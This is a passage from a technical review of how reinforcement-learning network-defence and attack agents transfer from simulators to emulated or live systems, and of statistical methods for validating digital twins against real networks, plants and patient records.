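The most direct way to find out how much a model's errors matter is to move a trained agent out of the model and measure its performance again. Most studies of automated network defence omit this step, and the rest usually move the agent only as far as an emulated network. Evidence from live systems comes mainly from other fields, such as fusion research, chemical production and video streaming.

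### Four tasks in CSLE

Hammar tested CSLE on four tasks: flow control, recovery control (restoring compromised copies of a service), replication control (adding or removing copies) and segmentation control (moving servers between network zones, changing access rules or shutting servers down). Some attackers followed a fixed strategy and others adapted to the defender.

During training, Hammar regularly ran the current strategy in both the identified model and the emulated twin, and repeated the experiments with five random seeds. The strategies did only slightly better in the model, which Hammar attributes to details the model leaves out, such as network delays and background processes. In the twin, the learned strategies clearly beat two fixed rules, one that blocked traffic at the 0.75 belief threshold and one that rebuilt a component whenever Snort raised an alert of at least medium priority.

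These results are good evidence that the identified models capture what matters in the twin. They provide little evidence about any other network, because the models' data came from the same twin. Hammar did not try the strategies in a production environment, "for safety and operational reasons", and writes that their performance there needs further study.

### The industrial replica at KTH

Le and Stadler trained three kinds of agent for their replica of a small water plant. The first received its belief from the particle filter, the second received only the latest packet counts, and the third received only the last four sets of counts. A fourth agent, which could see the true state and the attacker's actions, served as an idealised baseline.

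Each training run covered 5 million periods of 30 seconds, which would have taken almost five years in the replica. In the model, the strategies converged in about an hour on a laptop processor. Le and Stadler then tested each agent in the replica against all three of their scripted attackers. Testing an agent against one attacker took 20 episodes of 100 periods, or about 17 hours.

The agent with the particle filter did best against all three attackers. It did visibly worse in the replica than in the model, but its costs stayed near those of the fully informed baseline. Twenty episodes are enough to estimate a typical cost but may miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in one episode in 20 has a 36 percent chance of never occurring in the test, which matters if the failure is serious, such as an overflowing tank.

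The particle filter also used information that a real defender would lack. Its transition function includes the attacker's strategy, so the filter predicts the intruder's next step using a model of the attacker it faces.

If the filter models the exploring attacker but the intruder goes straight for a tank, few or none of the filter's 500 guesses at the state would include a corrupted tank. New packet counts can only give more weight to existing guesses, so the agent might not detect the tampering for some time. Le and Stadler do not report a test in which the filter models the wrong attacker.

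### Defenders in a 37-machine network

The agents in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* moved to an environment that differed more from their simulator. The simulator represents an attack as a path through a graph of possible steps, while the test took place in a cyber range, a virtual network that the Swedish Defence Research Agency runs for security exercises. The same group had earlier tested its agents only in simulation. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) says that a proper test in the emulated network would be a major task with little precedent.

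The network had 37 Windows and Linux machines, and an automated tool attacked it for two hours at a time. In some runs, simulated employees sent emails and opened files. Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut a machine down, cut it off from other parts of the network or do nothing. At every step, the defender lost points for each compromised machine and for each machine it had shut down or cut off.

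The researchers ran 134 of these two-hour episodes. They compared two trained agents with a fixed rule that responds to every alert and with a defender that never acts. One trained agent had practised with perfect alerts. The other had practised with a 1 percent rate of false alerts and a 1 percent rate of missed ones. Five people with experience in log analysis also did the task. The average costs with simulated employees present were:

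| Defender | Attacker on the shortest route | Attacker that explores |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Responds to every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained with perfect alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained with false and missed alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the attacker on the shortest route, doing nothing lost fewer points than any automated defence. That attacker compromised few valuable machines, while every false alarm led to a large penalty. Shutting down one employee's computer at the start of an episode loses 5 points a step, or 1,200 points over two hours. The agent trained with perfect alerts had not learned to discount false ones, and it did worse than the fixed rule.

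Training with errors more than halved the cost against this attacker, but the simulated error rate was still too low. With employees present, false alerts for each attack step in the agent's model occurred in 3.3 percent of time steps on average. At that rate, a two-hour episode would contain about eight false alerts per attack step, compared with two or three in training.

Against the exploring attacker, the trained agent's lead over doing nothing is uncertain, because each combination of agent, attacker and presence of employees had only about eight episodes and the agent's costs varied widely. The human results come from only three people against one attacker and two against the other, but the humans' advantage was large and came mostly from ignoring false alerts.

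The researchers also describe several differences between the simulator and the range:

- In the simulator, defensive actions always succeed. In the range, some commands failed because a message queue was full.
- The simulated attacker can be locked out completely. In the range, the machine where the attack began lacked monitoring software because of a setup mistake, so the defender could neither see nor remove the intruder there.
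- One type of alert that the agent knew from training never appeared in the range.
- In an early version, cutting off a machine also stopped its alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it.
- The simulated employees could originally switch machines back on after the defender had shut them down. The researchers removed this ability, although real employees have it.

At one point the attack tool stopped working properly, and the researchers mistook the lack of successful attacks for good defence. They found the fault only when they compared their agents with the defender that never acts. After that, they began each day with an undefended run to check that the attacks worked.

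### Attack agents

Researchers have also moved agents that attack networks. Companies could use these agents to find their own weaknesses. Their success is easier to measure because they either reach the target machine or do not. The results are less informative about defence, since an attack agent rarely has to interpret noisy alerts or avoid disturbing employees.

In *CybORG*, Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) trained 21 attack agents in a simulated network of three machines. All 21 learned to take control of a Windows server within ten steps. The researchers then ran each agent ten times on virtual machines, using real attack tools. The attacks succeeded in 139 of 210 runs, or 66 percent.

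Success rates varied widely around this average. Almost half the agents succeeded every time, and four never did, although all had passed the same test in the simulator. One agent failed because it did not route its attack around a firewall. Standen and colleagues think it had learned to rely on a detail in the simulator's observations that the emulator did not reproduce. A study that moved only one agent could therefore have reported a success rate anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

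Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, reduced such differences by generating the simulator from the emulator's records. Their system, CyGIL, comes from Canada's defence research agency. Its simulator is essentially a table that gives the probability of each new observation $o'$ after action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$\hat P(o' \mid o, a) = \frac{\text{number of times } o' \text{ followed } (o,a)}{\text{number of times } (o,a) \text{ occurred}}$$

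Training an agent entirely in the emulator took 7 to 20 days. Li and colleagues instead trained one there for 35.5 hours, built the table from its records and continued training in the simulator for 29 minutes. They returned to the emulator for another 1.1 hours to collect data along the more promising routes, then rebuilt the table. After four more minutes of simulated training, the agent took the best route in all 50 test runs in the emulator.

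The data collection method made a large difference. Ten days of random actions did not produce a good enough simulator, probably because random actions seldom reach the later stages of an attack. The table also needs a rule for combinations that never occurred. CyGIL uses an action's most common outcome, which for an attacker is usually no change. Li and colleagues note that this assumption suits defenders less well, since their actions usually have an effect.

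All 50 successes were on one network, and the table came from the same emulator that was used to test the agent. *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), a later paper from the project, considers networks that change after training, but describes the method for handling these changes as still under investigation.

In *NASimEmu*, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) report a single run of an attack agent on ten virtual machines, including the router and the attacker's own machine. The agent found and copied a protected file within 17 steps. The emulated network differed from the simulator in two ways: connections sometimes failed, and so did some exploits, for no obvious reason.

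The agent coped with both because it had no memory. A failed action left its observation unchanged, so it usually chose the same action again. Retrying works for temporary faults, but if an administrator had fixed the flaw, the agent could keep repeating an attack that could not succeed. Janisch and colleagues take the run as confirmation that the simulator is realistic, but one success shows only that transfer is possible, not how often it would work.

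### A smaller gap is not always a better agent

Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved attack agents from one simulator to another. They trained the agents in Cyberwheel, an environment from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that offers both simulation and emulation, and tested them in NetSecGame, a simulator from Prague. The two environments represent networks differently, so a hand-written program translated observations and actions into a shared set of attack stages.

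With this translation, an agent won 99.1 percent of its runs in Cyberwheel and 47.4 percent in NetSecGame. Saika and colleagues then added a neural network that learned to remove signs of which simulator an observation came from. An agent trained with this network won 60.5 percent in Cyberwheel and 45.2 percent in NetSecGame. The gap fell from 51.7 to 15.3 percentage points, but only because the agent did worse in Cyberwheel, and it did no better in NetSecGame.

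The added network did help in a third simulator, CyberBattleSim, which differs more from Cyberwheel. The agent won all 20 of its runs there with the network and none without it.

The evidence for virtual machines is much weaker. Saika and colleagues found that transferred agents used each type of action in similar proportions to an agent evaluated directly on the emulator. But two attackers can use the same actions in a different order, and only one may succeed. The researchers leave full tests in emulation to future work.

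### Faults in the simulator's code

Some transfer failures may come from programming errors. The CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions, are based on CybORG, and many researchers use the second challenge to compare network defenders. The public version includes only the simulator, and its developers have stopped work on the emulator, according to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024). Researchers who use that version can't repeat the original transfer test.

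Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found and corrected errors in three parts of the simulator:

- Actions: the simulator identified one type of decoy service as another, the defender could not remove a certain decoy, and some exploits failed on machines they should have worked on.
- Rewards: the defender was supposed to lose points when an attacker exploited a machine, but only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty.
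- Observations: the defender was much less likely to detect attacks on certain machines than on others.

An agent trained with the faulty rewards could learn to ignore some successful attacks, because ignoring them carried no penalty. Comparing agents within the simulator would not reveal the problem, since all of them would benefit from the same error.

Emerson and colleagues also wrote a simpler version, MiniCAGE, which runs up to about 1,000 times faster when it simulates many networks at once. To check that it matched the original, they paired three scripted defenders with two scripted attackers and ran each pair for 500 episodes. The average rewards in the two versions were almost identical.

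This is good evidence that the versions agree for those six pairs. But one of the defenders does nothing and the others follow simple rules, so a learning agent may find sequences of actions that none of these defenders tries. MiniCAGE also replaces the choice of decoy with a single action that picks the strongest decoy, so some strategies in the original have no exact equivalent.

Training directly in an emulated network avoids this kind of error. The defender in *FOE-Dreamer* trained for three days in an emulated network of eight machines, learning its own predictive model and practising mostly inside that model. Its losses were about half those of two standard learning methods with the same computing budget.

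An agent that acts once every five seconds can take at most about 52,000 actions in three days on a single network, about 1 percent of the steps in one of Le and Stadler's training runs. A method for such a network therefore has to learn from little data. The environment still used scripted attackers and simulated users, so transfer from an emulated network to a live one remains untested.

### Plasma in a fusion reactor

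Some of the clearest evidence of transfer from a simulator to a real machine comes from tokamaks, ring-shaped reactors that use magnetic fields to hold a hot, electrically charged gas called plasma. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici, Buchli and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network entirely in simulation to control 19 magnetic coils, updating its commands 10,000 times a second. They then ran it without further training on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. It held the plasma in several shapes and, in one experiment, kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

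The simulator used established equations for the plasma and the magnetic fields, but some quantities, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, were uncertain. The researchers varied these at random during training, within ranges based on earlier experiments. They also added sensor noise and power-supply delays. When the network reached conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable, they penalized it or ended the training run, so it learned to avoid those conditions. On the real machine, a conventional controller started the plasma and then handed over to the network.

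The first controllers left persistent errors in the plasma current. Tracey, Michi, Chervonyi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, reduced these errors and improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65 percent in simulation. New experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

A controller trained without a complete physical model can also work on a real tokamak. Seo, Kim, Jalalvand and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller on a neural network model of the DIII-D tokamak. The model had been trained on records of earlier experiments to predict when the plasma was likely to become unstable. In live experiments, the controller adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the predicted risk low. This approach requires records of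 many past instabilities on the same machine.

### A chemical plant

The evidence for the best-known chemical case comes from the companies involved. In 2022, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR announced that a reinforcement learning program had controlled part of a plant for 35 days. The program operated valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Experienced staff had set these valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not handle them well. The program had to keep the product within its specification and the liquid at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible.

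According to the companies, the program learned in a plant simulator, and engineers checked its decisions against past operating data before connecting it to the plant's existing control system. In 2023, after the program had been used for about another year, Yokogawa and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, announced that they had adopted it permanently. They reported that it used about 40 percent less steam than manual control.

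Long operation in a working plant is stronger evidence of usefulness than a short demonstration. But the announcements don't report any measured difference between the simulator and the column, so they can't show how accurate the simulator had to be. The comparison with manual control also comes from companies with an interest in the result.

### Video streaming

A large trial of video streaming had a less favourable result. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers, Zhu and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned viewers of the Puffer streaming service to different programs that chose video quality. Over about a year, the service streamed 38.6 years of video to more than 63,000 users.

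One of the programs, Pensieve, was trained by reinforcement learning in simulated networks. Such programs had done well in simulators and emulators, but on Puffer they struggled to beat a simple rule that chooses the quality based on how much video the viewer has buffered. Pensieve's viewers spent 0.17 percent of their time waiting for stalled video, compared with 0.19 percent under the simple rule, but their picture quality was slightly lower.

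The training networks lacked the variety of real internet connections. Real conditions also included rare, extreme cases that strongly affected the averages. Yan and colleagues showed this with their own program, Fugu. A version trained on emulated connections did well in emulation but poorly with real viewers.

They solved it by training Fugu on data from Puffer itself and having its neural network do less. The network predicts only how long the next pieces of video will take to arrive, and a conventional planning method uses these predictions to choose the video quality. Each prediction can be compared with the actual arrival time within seconds. In the trial, this version of Fugu did better overall than the other programs.

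### Why these cases crossed and network defence has not

The controllers that succeeded on physical machines were trained on models whose errors were limited and fairly stable. The laws that govern a plasma or a distillation column do not change between training and use, so engineers can concentrate on uncertain constants, delays and sensor noise. Puffer's researchers had no comparable model of the internet and had to replace emulated data with real data. Network defence is closer to Puffer's case, because alert rates depend on software, employees and attackers whose behaviour no established equations describe.

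Failures in the live cases also had minor consequences. A lost plasma ends one short experiment, and a bad streaming decision causes a brief pause. In the cooling experiments at Google, researchers kept fan speeds and valve openings within ranges known from past operation. A similar limit is harder to set for a defender, since shutting down a server may be harmless at night and very expensive during the day. Operators could restrict an agent to actions that are easy to reverse, but those may not be enough to stop an intruder.

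None of the live systems had an opponent searching for conditions that the controller handled badly, although a plasma can become unstable on its own. An intruder can find and exploit such conditions, for example by acting slowly enough to look like background noise or by causing false alarms until the defender shuts down its own network. An agent's average score against scripted attackers sets no lower bound on its performance against such an intruder.

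Intrusions are also too rare for a trial like Puffer's at a single company. Suppose one defender contains half of all serious intrusions and another contains 80 percent. A randomised trial would need about 78 serious intrusions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. If each company suffered one a year, a year-long trial would need about 78 companies, and half of them would have to use the worse defender.

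## Checking a twin against the real system

Engineers can compare a twin with the real system using recordings from a single site, whereas a randomised trial of live defenders would need dozens of companies. A close match supports an agent's test results only for the conditions the recordings cover, so a twin that passes every available comparison can still mislead an agent.

### Verification, validation and purpose

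*The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of the National Academies' report on digital twins, defines verification as checking whether a program correctly solves the equations of its model. It defines validation as checking how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. The CAGE simulator's missing penalties were a verification fault, because the program did not follow its own rules. A twin with too little background noise has a validation fault, because it runs as designed but differs from the real network.

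Engineers can verify a simulator without looking at the real system, but success in simulation doesn't validate it. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) reports that in a simulated task of sorting and placing instruments, an average of 97.5 percent of placements landed within 6 centimetres of their target. It adds that physical comparisons are still necessary. If the simulator calculates positions wrongly, later checks that rely on those positions can all accept the same mistake.

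Mertens and Denil use the Society for Computer Simulation's definition of validation, which requires the engineer to state, before any test, the conditions in which the model applies, the error that users can tolerate, and the model's purpose. A twin that predicts a web server's response time to within 10 percent on ordinary weekdays may still be far off during a flood of malicious requests. Its accuracy on response times is also no evidence that it produces realistic alerts for an agent to read.

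Published guidance is mostly general. In 2018 the engineering society ASME issued V&V 40, a standard that provides a risk-based framework for judging a model by factors such as the quality of its code and the form of its equations. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) finds a significant gap between such guidelines and a procedure that engineers could apply to a real twin. The National Academies say more research is needed on areas including continual validation and validation in conditions beyond the available data.

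The most direct way to test a twin for decision-making is to check whether it leads to the same decisions as the real system. Borges and colleagues do this for radio beams. If $I_v$ is the set of the $k$ best options according to the twin and $I_p$ the set of the $k$ best according to real measurements, the twin's score is

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{|I_v \cap I_p|}{k}$$

If the twin's list of four beams shares three with the real list, the score is 0.75. A robot can measure all 64 beams to produce the real list. A defender's options are harder to rank, because someone would have to try each one on the live network against the same attack. Most validation therefore compares measurements without testing how the remaining differences between the twin and the real system would affect decisions.

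### Paired experiments

do Amaral and Sofia set out a procedure for comparing a network with its twin:

1. Choose the measurements that matter for the intended use, and a tolerance for each. For example, the 95th percentile of delay, the value that 95 percent of measurements stay at or below, might have to agree within 20 percent.
2. Run the same test on the network and the twin at the same time, for equally long periods.
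3. Decide before collecting any data which runs will count as failed, and apply the same rule to both.
4. Take all measurements with one script, and log the exact commands and raw output.
5. Compare the distributions, report the number of samples, and state whether the twin meets each tolerance.

They also require validation data that the engineers did not use for calibration.

For any percentile $p$, they calculate the relative error between the twin's value $Q_p^{\text{twin}}$ and the network's value $Q_p^{\text{real}}$:

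$$E_p = \frac{Q_p^{\text{twin}} - Q_p^{\text{real}}}{Q_p^{\text{real}}}$$

They tried the comparison on five small computers that share a Wi-Fi network:

| Measurement | Real network | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip delay, median | 22.3 ms | 22.7 ms |
| Round-trip delay, 95th percentile | 232.6 ms | 26.8 ms |
| Packet loss, mean | 8.49% | 8.50% |
| UDP throughput, mean | 7.12 Mbit/s | 7.15 Mbit/s |
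| TCP throughput, mean | 9.19 Mbit/s | 3.68 Mbit/s |

The twin's median delay was 1.8 percent too high, but its 95th percentile was 88 percent too low. Interference on the real Wi-Fi sometimes delayed packets by several seconds, which the emulation software can't reproduce because its delays stay within fixed bounds. The twin also produced no delays shorter than 19.9 ms, while 48 percent of the real delays were shorter than that.

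Suppose an agent treats a delay above 200 ms as a sign of an attack and measures the delay every 30 seconds. It would raise at least 144 false alarms a day on the real network but few or none in the twin. This twin would still pass a check that set a tolerance only for the median.

The study did not follow its own procedure, as Amaral and Sofia acknowledge. They measured the real network in May 2026 and the twin a week later. The real network's daily median delay ranged from 10.6 ms to 47.7 ms, so the twin's 22.7 ms was more than double the lowest value and less than half the highest. The rules for excluding runs also differed. The close match in packet loss depends on leaving out five sessions in which the twin lost every packet of the UDP test. Including them would raise the twin's mean loss to 15 percent. Sixty sessions on the real network were unusable because an option was missing from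 the test command. The results are better evidence for the value of the procedure than for the accuracy of this twin.

Even a properly paired test covers only the actions that engineers take during it. Here they sent test packets and data streams, so the test did not exercise the parts of the twin that an agent would depend on when resetting servers or blocking addresses. Engineers could include some harmless defensive actions, such as resetting a spare server on each network and timing how long it takes to come back.

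### Comparing whole distributions

A twin can match the live network's average alert count even when an agent would behave very differently on the two systems. Suppose the twin produces 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 alerts per interval, each equally often. The live network produces 4 alerts in 90 percent of intervals and 64 in the other 10 percent, when backup jobs are running. Both average 10 alerts per interval, but the 95th percentile is 12 in the twin and 64 on the live network. With no intruder present, a defender that raises an alarm above 20 alerts per interval would raise none in the twin and 288 a day on the live network.

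A distribution test would expose this difference. Let $F(x)$ be the share of intervals with at most $x$ alerts. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two shares:

$$D = \max_x \big| F_{\text{twin}}(x) - F_{\text{real}}(x) \big|$$

In the example, 90 percent of the live system's intervals have 7 alerts or fewer, but none of the twin's do, so $D$ is 0.9. If the two distributions were identical, $D$ would exceed about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ in 5 percent of comparisons, where $n$ is the number of independent intervals from each system. For 100 intervals from each, this limit is 0.19, so the twin clearly fails.

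The test is much weaker at finding rare differences. Suppose the live network behaves like the twin in 98 percent of intervals and produces 64 alerts in each of the others. The largest gap is then only 0.02, and the 95th percentile is 12 in both systems. The engineers would need more than 9,000 intervals from each system, or about three days of recording, before they could expect a gap of that size to exceed the limit. During that time, the defender would raise 58 false alarms a day. If engineers already know the agent's threshold, they should compare how often each system exceeds it.

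A distribution of alert counts also leaves out their order. The twin and the live network might have identical distributions, with high counts in 2 percent of normal intervals, but the high counts could occur at random in the twin and always in pairs on the live network. A defender that acts on two high counts in a row would then raise about one false alarm a day in the twin and 29 on the live network.

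### Aligning sequences

Comparing two recordings minute by minute does take order into account, but it penalises a small delay heavily. Suppose a real tank's inlet valve sticks for a minute while the tank fills, and the twin's valve does not. The twin's last reading is also too high:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real level (mm) | 500 | 508 | 515 | 515 | 523 | 530 |
| Twin's level (mm) | 500 | 508 | 516 | (gap) | 524 | 538 |

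With the gap, four pairs agree within 1 mm and only the last pair differs by a lot. Without it, the twin's fourth reading, 524 mm, would pair with the real 515 mm, and its fifth, 538 mm, with the real 523 mm, so the twin would seem wrong from the fourth minute on.

Muñoz, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Fidelity of a Physical and a Digital Twin*, find such alignments with an algorithm that biologists use to compare DNA. The user sets a maximum acceptable distance for each measurement. Two readings $x$ and $y$ closer than this distance $m$ count as a match and earn a score of

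$$1 - \frac{|x-y|}{m}$$

With a distance of 4 mm, the four matches in the example score 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75, and the last pair is a mismatch that scores 0. Opening a gap lowers the total more than extending one, so if the twin lacks a whole stretch of behaviour, the alignment tends to contain one long gap instead of many short ones. The algorithm finds the alignment with the highest total.

Muñoz and colleagues then report the share of readings that match, the average distance between the aligned recordings, and the largest distance. The share is essential because a distance calculated from only a few matches would mean little. In the example, the matched pairs differ by only 0.5 mm on average, but a third of the real readings have no match. The largest distance matters when exceeding a limit even once would do harm, as when a tank overflows.

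Dynamic time warping is a related method that has no gaps. It lets one reading pair with several, and finds the pairing with the smallest total difference. If $d(i,j)$ is the difference between the $i$th real reading and the $j$th reading from the twin, the smallest total up to that pair is

$$D(i,j) = d(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

In the example, the twin's 516 mm pairs with both real readings of 515 mm. The total is 11 mm, and 8 mm of that comes from the last pair. Mertens and Denil describe a study that applied this method to a small laboratory production line, with one threshold for a warning and a higher one for declaring that the twin had failed.

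Muñoz and colleagues tested their method on an elevator at the University of Mondragon in Spain, using a commercial simulator as its twin. They recorded acceleration about 11 times a second while the elevator went from the fourth floor to the ground and back. Someone had started the real elevator by hand, so the recordings were slightly out of step. The large accelerations agreed well, but the simulator lacked a small extra movement that the real elevator makes to soften each stop. This difference might not matter for estimating travel times, but the university was particularly interested in passenger comfort.

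The standard alignment algorithm worked poorly on this recording because the elevator spent long periods standing still or moving at a constant speed. Those periods produce many easy matches, so Muñoz and colleagues gave them less weight. Uneventful periods in security logs would need less weight too. If an intrusion affects 10 of the 2,880 intervals in a day, a twin that gets all 10 wrong can still match 99.7 percent of the log.

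An alignment can also understate errors that matter to an agent. Suppose a server takes three minutes to restart on the live network and one minute in the twin. This appears in the alignment as a short gap, but the missing delay can lead an agent to repeat an action too soon. Engineers should therefore set a separate tolerance for timing.

How much timing should count towards a score is a matter of judgement. *EnvTrace* (van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) compares control programs for an X-ray instrument by running a reference program and a new program in the same twin, recording every change to the motors and other devices, and aligning the recordings. For tasks that do not involve temperature, the order and values of the changes make up 80 percent of the score, and timing makes up 20 percent. A program that sends every command correctly but at the wrong pace still scores at least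 80 percent.

That weighting suits their purpose because two correct programs can work at different speeds, but it would be too lenient for comparing a twin with a plant. Their twin tracks motor positions but deliberately leaves out detector images and the exact physics of heating. A perfect score means that two programs behave alike in the twin, but it provides no evidence about whether the real instrument would respond as the twin does.

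### Locating a mismatch

Two faults in a twin can cancel out, so that its output looks right although its parts are wrong. Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026), in *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins*, look for such faults by reusing records of what went into the real system. In a call centre, for example, the inputs are the times at which customers call and the lengths of their calls, and the output could be the average wait. The method works as follows:

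1. Start the model in the state that the real system was in at the beginning of a period, such as an hour.
2. Take some of the inputs for that period from the records, and let the model generate the others at random.
3. Run the model many times, and calculate the share of runs with an output no higher than the real one.
4. Do the same for every period, and test whether the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
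5. Repeat the whole test with other combinations of recorded and simulated inputs.

If the model is right, the real output is like one more run of the model, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the simulated outputs. Using ranks also lets engineers pool busy and quiet periods, whose outputs would otherwise have different distributions. If $U_{(1)}, \dots, U_{(T)}$ are the shares from $T$ periods in ascending order, their distance from an even spread is

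$$W = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\,U_{(t)} - \frac{2t-1}{2T}\,\right|$$

The distance is close to 0 for an even spread. It reaches 0.5 if the real output is always above or always below every simulated output.

Ghasemloo and colleagues demonstrate the method on a queue with one server. In the "real" system, itself a simulation, one customer arrives per minute on average and the server can handle two. In the faulty model, the rates are 1.5 and 2.5. The long-run average time between a customer's arrival and departure is one divided by the difference between the two rates, which is one minute in both cases. Mixing recorded and simulated inputs breaks this coincidence:

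| Arrivals | Service times | Average time in theory | Distance $W$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 1 min | 0.038 | 0.758 |
| Recorded | Simulated | 0.67 min | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Simulated | Recorded | 2 min | 0.5 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed if the model were right. The test detects no fault when both inputs are simulated, but the fault is obvious when either input is taken from the records.

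Such a fault may be harmless while the system runs as usual, but it matters once an agent changes something. Suppose a defender considers inspecting every request, which would slow the server by 40 percent. In the real system, the server could then handle 1.2 customers per minute while one arrived per minute, and the average time would rise to five minutes. In the model, the server would handle 1.5 customers per minute while 1.5 arrived, and the queue would grow without limit. An agent trained in the model would therefore reject a defence that is slow but workable.

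A second experiment shows how the method can locate a fault. Jobs passed through three stations in a row, and the model set the second station's average service time at two minutes instead of one. Ghasemloo and colleagues tried the combinations of recorded and simulated inputs over 24 half-hour periods, with 50 runs for each period. The distance fell sharply whenever they used the recorded service times from the second station, which identified that station as the main source of the error.

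Both "real" systems were simulations with known faults, so the experiments show that the method can work, but they don't show how well it works on messy records. The number of combinations to test also roughly doubles with each added input, reaching 1,023 for ten inputs, although engineers can choose a smaller set that still separates the main effects.

The method assumes that the model's structure is right and only its inputs are wrong. A twin that omits the traffic caused by its own resets breaks this assumption. Running the model with all inputs taken from the records would be a useful first check, because any remaining difference in output would point to the structure. Even then, such a twin could pass if the records contain no resets, and later mislead an agent that uses resets. The method also needs a record of each input. A defender has records of client arrivals, but seldom of what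 an intruder did at each step.

### Refuting predictions about actions

A twin for an agent has to predict the effects of actions, and ordinary records can mislead engineers about those effects. Cornish and colleagues give the example of engineers checking a twin of a car model against records from a fleet. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends a car with worn pads into a skid. Drivers know how old their pads are and avoid braking hard on worn ones, so hard braking always works in the records, which do not include the age of the pads. A twin that ignores worn pads will therefore match the records better than one that models them correctly.

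Cornish and colleagues call a twin interventionally correct if it produces the same distribution of outcomes as the real system would for every sequence of actions. They point to a basic result in statistics that even infinitely many records of what people chose to do can't establish this. Each record contains the outcome of only the actions people took, and cases in which they chose different actions may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

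To certify a twin from records, engineers must make a further assumption, usually that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. This is true in a randomised trial. It is also true if the process is deterministic and the records include its full state, which may be a reasonable approximation for some simple physical equipment. The assumption is rarely plausible for a security team, whose members act on experience, conversations and hunches.

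Records can nevertheless refute a twin. Let $Q$ be the average outcome if people always took a certain action. Suppose they took it in a share $p$ of the recorded cases, with an average outcome of $\bar y$, and that every outcome lies between $y_{\text{lo}}$ and $y_{\text{up}}$. The outcomes in the other cases are unknown, but they can't lie outside these limits, so

$$p\,\bar y + (1-p)\,y_{\text{lo}} \;\le\; Q \;\le\; p\,\bar y + (1-p)\,y_{\text{up}}$$

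Suppose a security team cut off the affected server in 80 percent of its incidents and contained the intruder in 90 percent of those. In the other 20 percent of incidents, cutting off the server might have worked anywhere from never to every time, so always cutting it off would have contained between 72 and 92 percent of intruders. This range holds however the team decided when to cut off the server, so a twin that predicts 60 percent for always cutting it off is wrong.

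A twin that predicts a 75 percent success rate and one that predicts 90 percent both pass the test. A direct comparison with the records would favour the second, because it matches the recorded rate. But the team may have cut off servers mainly when it had caught the intruder early, so the true rate could be 75 percent. In that case, an agent trained in the 90 percent twin would cut off servers too readily, even though the twin had passed.

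The range between the limits is $1-p$ times the full range of outcomes, so the test is weak for actions that people rarely took. If the team had cut off servers in only 10 percent of incidents, with the same success rate, any prediction between 9 and 99 percent would pass. An agent is most useful when it finds responses that people have not tried, but the test can refute almost no predictions about those responses.

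Small samples widen the range further. With the cautious confidence limits that Cornish and colleagues use, 100 incidents would lower the bound of 72 percent to about 58 percent, which would no longer rule out the twin that predicts 60 percent. A thousand incidents would lower the bound only to about 68 percent, which would still rule out the twin, but few companies have that many serious incidents on record.

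Sequences of actions are even harder to check, because few records contain the right sequence. If each of four steps matches half the time, independently of the others, only about 6 percent of the records match at every step. Cornish and colleagues therefore derived bounds for subgroups defined by what happened during the sequence. Doctors may treat patients with certain readings similarly, so within such a subgroup $p$ can be much larger and the bounds narrower.

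Cornish and colleagues tested the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, a program that simulates the human body. They used records from 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used 5 percent of the patients to choose what to test and the rest for the tests. They followed each patient for four hours, with 25 possible combinations of fluids and drugs each hour, and simulated 26,115 patients under the same treatments.

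The records refuted some of the 1,442 hypotheses about the simulator's averages, and the refuted ones covered ten body measurements. Pulse consistently gave values that were too low for blood chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose. The records refuted 24 of the 94 hypotheses about chloride. The older bounds, which ignore what happens between the first and last readings, refuted only one of 46.

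The results also show that comparing a twin's predictions directly with recorded values can be misleading. Pulse's predictions of blood bicarbonate for one group of patients were close to the recorded values, but the bounds refuted them. The bounds did not refute its predictions for another group, although these were further from the recorded values.

The rejected hypotheses are strong evidence of particular faults in Pulse, because the method corrected for the large number of tests and made no assumption about why doctors chose their treatments. Those that were not rejected are much weaker evidence that Pulse is right. The method assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the records, but an intruder may adapt to a new defender and behave differently.

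### How often developers check

Surveys suggest that many developers do little checking of this kind. Mertens and Denil quote a review of software engineering for twins that found a "vanishingly low" number of publications on checking twins against their counterparts during operation. Muñoz and colleagues likewise find that most work is about designing and deploying twins, and only a few studies are about validation.

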